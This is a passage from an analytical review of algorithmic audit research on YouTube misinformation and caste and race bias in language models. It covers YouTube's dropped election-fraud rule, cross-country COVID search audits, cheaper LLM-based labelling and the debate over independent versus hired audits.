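The choice of seeds is a bigger problem. About a quarter of the videos in the Twitter dataset were no longer on YouTube or had become private by the time the researchers drew their sample, so every seed was a video that YouTube had left up. Many were probably also exempt from the rule because they were uploaded before its cut-off of 9 December. Abilov and colleagues collected their tweets between 23 October and 16 December 2020, so most of the videos must have been uploaded before the cut-off. One of the paper's examples of a supporting video is a recording of a Georgia Senate committee hearing dated 3 December, which YouTube could leave up without breaking its promise, even though it may well mislead viewers.

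The best sign of removals is in a footnote, which reports that 67 of the 124 supporting videos the group labelled by hand had been removed from the platform by the time of the analysis. A more direct test of the rule would have compared removal rates for similar videos uploaded shortly before and shortly after 9 December.

The fixed order of the phases also makes the trails harder to interpret. Every participant got supporting seeds first and opposing seeds last, so a change in the news or in YouTube's algorithm during those nine days could look like an effect of the seeds. If the history was not fully deleted, the supporting phase could also have affected the neutral one. That might explain why neutral seeds led to more misinformation, although the similar scores in the incognito windows make this less likely. Another possible explanation is that some of the neutral seeds came from Fox News,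 which was also the largest source of supporting videos in the trails.

### YouTube drops the rule

The group presented its paper at a conference in late April 2023. On 2 June, YouTube ended the policy and stopped removing false claims of widespread fraud in 2020 and other past presidential elections. YouTube said in *An update on our approach to US election misinformation* (2023) that it had removed tens of thousands of videos under the policy. It acknowledged that the removals curbed some misinformation, but argued that they could also restrict political speech "without meaningfully reducing the risk of violence or other real-world harm".

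YouTube published no evidence for that judgement. When a reporter asked how the company had reached it, a spokesperson pointed back to the statement, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2023). The statement doesn't mention the audit. YouTube still banned content that misled people about how to vote or encouraged interference in elections, and it still promised to favour authoritative sources in search and recommendations.

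The evidence on what happened after YouTube lifted its ban is mixed. In *Changes in YouTube's Content Moderation Policy Had Little Detectable Impact*, Pisharody, Norton and colleagues (2025) compared data from before and after the change, drawn from YouTube, Facebook, Google and conspiracy groups on Telegram. They detected no short-term rise in the supply of election-denial content or the demand for it with any of three statistical methods. They suggest that lifting a ban has little immediate effect once the banned content has already been marginalized.

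The progressive watchdog Media Matters studied YouTube during four months of the 2024 campaign. The Japan Times (2024), reporting on its work, said YouTube had become a home for election conspiracy theories within months of the change. Both accounts could be right, since a short-term study can't rule out growth during a later campaign with Trump on the ballot. But a study of the campaign season can't show how much of that material the old rule would have kept off the site.

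YouTube later offered some banned creators a chance to return. Its parent company, Alphabet, announced the offer in a letter from its lawyers to the House Judiciary Committee on 23 September 2025. CBS News' *YouTube to start bringing back accounts of creators banned for misinformation* reported that the offer covered people banned under former rules on COVID-19 and elections. The process opened on 9 October, according to Bloomberg Government's *YouTubers Banned Over Covid, Election Misinfo May Soon Return* (2025).

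When YouTube launched the pilot, it said banned creators could ask to start a new channel a year after their ban. The pilot doesn't restore their old channels or subscribers. Creators may re-upload old videos that comply with the current rules, which no longer forbid claims that the 2020 election was stolen. In August 2026, YouTube still described the program as a gradual pilot.

Political pressure may have played a part in this. Alphabet said in its letter that the Biden administration had pressed the company over certain user content. Raskin (2025), the committee's senior Democrat, called that a "coerced confession" and said none of the 20 Alphabet employees the committee interviewed had testified to coercion. He also pointed out that within days of the letter, YouTube had agreed to pay $24.5 million to settle a lawsuit by Trump over his suspended account. He asked what the Trump administration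 had promised or threatened, but offered no direct evidence of a deal.

YouTube hasn't restored the rule. As of March 2026, its *Elections misinformation policies* listed voter suppression, false claims about candidates' eligibility and incitement to interfere with elections, but nothing about the results of past elections. *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026), which sets out Google's plans, doesn't mention past results either.

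Nobody appears to have repeated the election audit since YouTube dropped the rule. The closest recent work, *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube Political and Misinformation* (Chouaki, Nazir and Siby, 2026), tests whether reading news elsewhere on the web changes what YouTube recommends. Bots visited news articles and then collected recommendations from YouTube's homepage. In Chrome, which allowed tracking, the recommended videos became slightly more similar to claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated false, by 0.0134 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. There was no such increase in Brave, a browser that blocks tracking. These results are preliminary and cover misinformation in general. The measure compares only wording, so a video debunking a false claim could score as high as one promoting it.

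## Comparing countries, auditing language models, and the case for audits in AI governance (2023-2026)

Mitra's first three audits examined what platforms show people in the United States. Early in 2023, her group started comparing countries. *Algorithmic Behaviors Across Regions* (Jung, Juneja and Mitra, 2024) measured how much COVID-19 misinformation YouTube's search returned in the United States and in South Africa. Earlier reports had accused YouTube of neglecting misinformation in the Global South (broadly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America), but few auditors had tested this.

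### Twelve bots in six cities

PesaCheck, an African fact-checking organisation, picked eight topics that attract COVID-19 misinformation worldwide, such as 5G and Bill Gates, and supplied 362 videos about them. The researchers drew 48 search queries from those videos and from PesaCheck's own keywords. All the queries were in English, so the results don't cover searches in Zulu or Afrikaans. English is commonly spoken in both countries, but only about a tenth of South Africans speak it as a first language.

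Bots ran the queries for ten days in Los Angeles, Houston, Jacksonville, Johannesburg, Durban and Cape Town. Each city had one pair of twin accounts to measure chance differences. Every bot sorted the results of each search in four ways and saved the top 50, which produced 915,440 results and 10,139 different videos.

Making a bot appear to be in Durban was difficult. A study of Google that preceded the work by Jung and her co-authors had fed the browser false coordinates, which costs almost nothing. That method failed on YouTube because the site used the bot's IP address to determine its location and ignored the coordinates.

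Auditors who relied on coordinates would have searched from the same place six times and could have concluded that YouTube treats the two countries alike.

The team therefore needed South African internet addresses. Amazon's cloud service had only one African location, in Cape Town. Nearly every company that rents out addresses either didn't cover the three cities or charged too much, but one provider worked. Jung and colleagues write that these obstacles make large audits in the Global South too expensive or, in some cases, impossible.

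### A consistent difference of 0.05

The researchers and paid online workers labelled 3,075 videos by hand, and a classifier with 85% accuracy labelled the remaining English videos. That figure is more informative than the 91% in the election audit, because videos supporting misinformation made up about a quarter of the hand-labelled set.

Of the top ten results, 31.55% supported COVID-19 misinformation and 36.03% opposed it. These figures combine both countries and all four sort orders, and some of the queries were keywords that fact-checkers use to find false videos. An ordinary search would probably return less misinformation. The table gives the average misinformation bias score of the top ten results.

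| Sort order | United States | South Africa | Effect size r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance (the default) | −0.26 | −0.21 | 0.86 |
| Upload date | 0.09 | 0.09 | not significant |
| View count | −0.17 | −0.16 | not significant |
| Rating | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.48 |

Under the default order, results in both countries leaned against misinformation, but less so in South Africa. The paper calls the effect large because r is 0.86. However, r measures how consistently two groups differ, so even a tiny difference can produce a high r if it is consistent.

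The Mann-Whitney test behind it uses only the order of the scores. The published values fit 30 scores for each country, one per city per day. Pairing every American score with every South African one gives 900 pairs, and U is the number of pairs in which the American score is higher. With n₁ and n₂ scores in the two groups:

$$z = \frac{|U - n_1 n_2/2|}{\sqrt{n_1 n_2 (n_1+n_2+1)/12}} \qquad r = \frac{z}{\sqrt{n_1+n_2}}$$

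For the default order, U was 0, which means every South African score was higher than every American one. This gives z = 6.65 and r = 0.86, the highest r possible with 30 scores per country. The value of r would be the same whether the gap between the two countries' scores was 0.05 or 1.

The gap is 0.05 on a scale from −1 to +1. In a list of ten, replacing a neutral video at rank eight with one that supports misinformation adds 3/55, or about 0.05, to the score. Few people would notice that, although it could matter across millions of searches. Switching the sort order from relevance to rating had a much larger effect, raising the American score by 0.42.

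The gaps within single topics were no larger, at most 0.04. South African results were worse for 5G, Bill Gates and the contents of vaccines, while American results were worse for how the virus spreads. Jung and colleagues point out that the 5G conspiracy theory had led people in South Africa to burn down towers, so even slightly worse 5G results there are a concern.

When the researchers counted the top 40 or 50 results, the United States had more misinformation. They infer that YouTube pushes such videos down the list for Americans without removing them. That would explain the pattern, but the bots recorded only the order of the results, not the reason for it. The audit also found more misinformation in Houston than in Los Angeles. The evidence for this difference is weaker than the paper suggests, because its test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03, not below 0.01 as printed.

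### Cheaper labels

Labelling limits how often researchers can repeat an audit. Jung, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *MythTriage*, developed a cheaper labelling method and used it to study myths about opioid addiction on YouTube. These myths include the claims that medication for addiction merely replaces one drug with another and that kratom, a drug some people take in place of opioids, is safe and non-addictive.

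Six clinical researchers first labelled 310 videos for eight myths. Of ten language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o matched their labels best, so the team had it label another 1,466 videos and used those labels to train a much smaller model. The small model then handled the easy cases. Videos went to GPT-4o when the small model had low confidence or had chosen a label that it tended to get wrong in earlier tests.

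The full dataset had about 164,000 recommended videos, which required 1.3 million labels. Only 5.4% of them went to GPT-4o. The accuracy measure in the table, macro F1, averages the F1 scores for the three labels (supporting, opposing and neither), so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

| Method | Macro F1, by myth | Estimated hours | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical experts | (the standard) | 8,209 | $59,500 |
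| GPT-4o for every label | 0.82–0.87 | 1,240 | $21,800 |
| MythTriage | 0.68–0.86 | 300 | $1,282 |

(The cost for experts assumes the federal minimum wage, so the real saving would be much larger.)

The accuracy figures come from a test set that the researchers deliberately filled with relevant videos. For seven of the eight myths, the small model deferred 28% to 67% of the labels in this set to GPT-4o, far more than in the full dataset. A further check gave reassuring scores of 0.77 to 1, but it covered only 100 videos.

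About 20% of search results supported at least one myth, and 30% opposed one. Kratom was the worst topic, with 36% supporting and 22% opposing. As in the COVID-19 audit, sorting by anything other than relevance brought up more misinformation.

Of the videos recommended one step from the search results, 4.9% supported a myth, and the share fell to 0.3% by the fifth step. But recommendations from videos that supported a myth led to other such videos 12.7% of the time at the first step and 22.2% by the fifth. The later figures may be unreliable, because three wrong labels in a thousand would be enough to produce a share of 0.3%. The researchers collected all the data without user accounts, so the study didn't measure what someone with a history of watching such videos would see.

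### Two colleagues discuss an applicant

An auditor of a language model has to invent a situation and judge the free text the model produces, because there is no ranked list to score. In *They are uncultured* (2024), Dammu, Jung and colleagues, with Mitra as senior author, chose hiring as the situation because companies had begun to sell recruitment tools that run on these models.

Each prompt introduced two colleagues and began their conversation about a job applicant. In half the prompts, the colleagues were white and the applicant was Black. In the other half, the colleagues were Brahmins, traditionally the highest caste in India, and the applicant was a Dalit, from the group at the bottom of the caste hierarchy. The opening lines mentioned the applicant's group, and the model wrote the rest. For each of four jobs (software developer, doctor, nurse and teacher), each of eight models produced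 30 conversations on race and 30 on caste, for a total of 1,920.

The researchers took seven kinds of harm from social science:

- categorization threat: stereotyping or judging the applicant by group
- morality threat: treating the group as immoral
- competence threat: treating the group as incompetent
- realistic threat: treating the group as a danger to the colleagues' safety, power or resources
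- symbolic threat: treating the group as a danger to the colleagues' values
- disparagement: suggesting that the group is inferior
- opportunity harm: making the applicant less likely to get the job because of the group

One conversation from Meta's Llama-2-7b contained the line "But we can't have a Dalit teaching our children." Common tools for detecting toxic language rarely flagged such conversations, which seldom contain slurs or profanity.

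Three of the researchers labelled 100 conversations, and GPT-4-Turbo labelled the rest. It agreed with the human labels 76% to 93% of the time, depending on the harm. Those figures are probably a little high, because the team tried 31 prompts on the same 100 conversations and kept the best one.

At least one harm appeared in 68.85% of the caste conversations and 47.81% of the race conversations. The figure for all conversations is about 58%, not the 48% given in the University of Washington (2024) press release. All six open models produced harmful text on both subjects. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced none on race but some on caste. GPT-4-Turbo produced almost none on either, though it also did the grading.

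The contrast between caste and race is the strongest result, since the two sets of prompts had the same structure. It suggests that developers had trained their models to avoid racism more thoroughly than caste prejudice. The percentages are weaker evidence about hiring. A model asked to continue a scene between two colleagues who have just brought up an applicant's caste may write prejudiced dialogue because the scene seems to call for it. The study didn't test whether the same model would rank a Dalit applicant lower.

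### Caste bias in newer models

All eight models are now obsolete, and nobody seems to have run the same test on their successors. Other tests still find caste bias, but they measure different things.

In *ImplicitBBQ*, Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models short stories about two people and asked questions that the stories didn't answer, so the correct reply was "unknown". When the stories named each person's group, the models mostly gave that reply. When a detail such as a Brahmin's sacred thread hinted at the group, they gave stereotyped answers much more often, and caste produced the most bias of six categories. Adding worked examples to the prompt cut this bias by 79% overall but left caste bias at four times the level of any other category.

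In *RupeeBias*, Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, for advice on pay and prices in India's technology sector. Changing only the person's stated identity changed the answer by 20.2% on average. The average was 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7, 19.0% for GPT-5.4 and 37.9% for Sarvam 105B, an Indian model. The study varied six kinds of identity, including caste, and for most models the largest gaps were between urban and rural people.

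The 20.2% averages the size of the differences regardless of direction, so a model that reacts erratically to any change of wording would score high even without prejudice. To separate prejudice from erratic behaviour, Nair and colleagues checked whether a model kept favouring the same groups. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most consistent, with fairly small gaps, while Sarvam 105B had large gaps and little consistency.

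In *Sima AIunty* (2026), Naik, Kar and colleagues had five families of models rate matrimonial profiles. Matches within a caste scored up to about 30% higher than matches between castes, and Dalit candidates received an extra penalty. The prompts assigned each model the role of a bride or groom of a particular caste, so some of these differences may accurately reflect how people choose.

Mitra's group has also tested whether language models treat people differently according to their role. In *Who's Asking?*, Kaur, Ayad and colleagues (2026) asked five models the same questions about opioid addiction in the role of a patient, a caregiver or a practitioner. The models gave patients and caregivers more supportive answers (+17%) with less factual content (−19%) than they gave practitioners.

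Mitra also has a Fulbright-Nehru project on auditing AI for cultural risks. It covers language models and image generators in high-stakes uses in the Global South, according to her profile page (*Tanushree Mitra*) from USIEF, the foundation that runs the fellowship in India. She plans to combine software, crowd workers and experts to evaluate those risks at scale.

### Mitra's case for audits

Mitra argues for auditing platforms because they are secretive. She sees a further problem with language models because anyone can build a product on one. In a University of Washington release, she said "it's almost like we're in a Wild West of LLMs", in which a startup can use a model for hiring while the public has "little sense of what guardrails any given model has in place". Her co-author Hayoung Jung said in the same release that regulating models requires thorough ways of evaluating them.

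Both the South African audit and *They are uncultured* repeat the argument about public pressure that Mitra and Juneja made about Amazon, again citing work by Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini. The University of Washington Information School reports that MIT Technology Review cited *They are uncultured* in an article on caste bias in OpenAI's models.

A different approach is to help users directly. In a short position paper, *Algorithmic nudge*, Juneja and Mitra (2022) propose messages that explain why an algorithm is showing someone problematic content. Some messages would also warn users, for example by telling a person who searches YouTube for "election fraud proof" that the search could fill their future recommendations with misinformation. Others would suggest a remedy, such as deleting an anti-vaccine video from the watch history.

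The paper reports no test of these messages and doesn't settle how often they should appear or whether people would trust them. It doesn't discuss audits either, so the idea that audits could supply the evidence for the warnings is an inference. The election audit shows why that evidence would matter, since searches for fraud claims mostly returned videos opposing them.

Mitra's practice also suggests that audits should be independent and repeatable. Her group picks its own questions, works without the companies' cooperation and has released datasets and trained models. Its independence has limits, since Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, helped fund *They are uncultured*, in which OpenAI's models performed best. Nothing indicates that the grant affected the results.

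### Auditors with and without permission

Raji has since argued that audits alone are unlikely to hold companies to account. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, credit outside investigators with prompting lawsuits, recalls and redesigned algorithms. But they warn that a company can ignore an audit, or use a good result to distract from other failures, a practice often called audit-washing. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised perfect accuracy as measured by a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. That result did not address the legal complaints about how the company had collected images of people's faces.

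Raji and colleagues draw on fields such as finance and food safety to compare audit systems by how they choose targets, protect auditors' independence, grant access, set professional standards and require action afterwards. Mitra's audits do well on independence, but they have no special access and companies don't have to respond to them. The lack of access limits what the audits can prove. In South Africa, researchers could use bots to show that results differed, but they would have needed YouTube's records to show why.

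Auditors can also lack a standard to judge results against. In the election audit, Mitra's group could hold YouTube to its own published rule. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026) notes that India has no binding requirement for bias audits, so an auditor testing for caste bias there has no legal threshold to apply.

The European Union's Digital Services Act addresses some of these gaps. Article 37 requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit of their compliance at least once a year. Under Article 40, approved researchers can obtain internal data to study "systemic risks in the Union". A regulator decides on their requests, so the company doesn't choose who investigates it. Internal data could let researchers examine causes as well as outputs, but a comparison of South Africa with the United States would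 be hard to justify as research on European risks. Raji and colleagues criticize the Act for limiting this access to academics.

Auditors hired by a company may see training data, internal tests and records of decisions that Mitra's group can't access. But Raji and colleagues warn that the company can distort a hired consultant's findings if it controls their publication. Their example is the consulting company ORCAA's audit of HireVue, which sells AI hiring tools.

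A hired auditor has little reason to look for caste bias if the contract doesn't include it. Researchers who don't need permission can still look for it, as long as the company doesn't block their accounts and they can afford the IP addresses.
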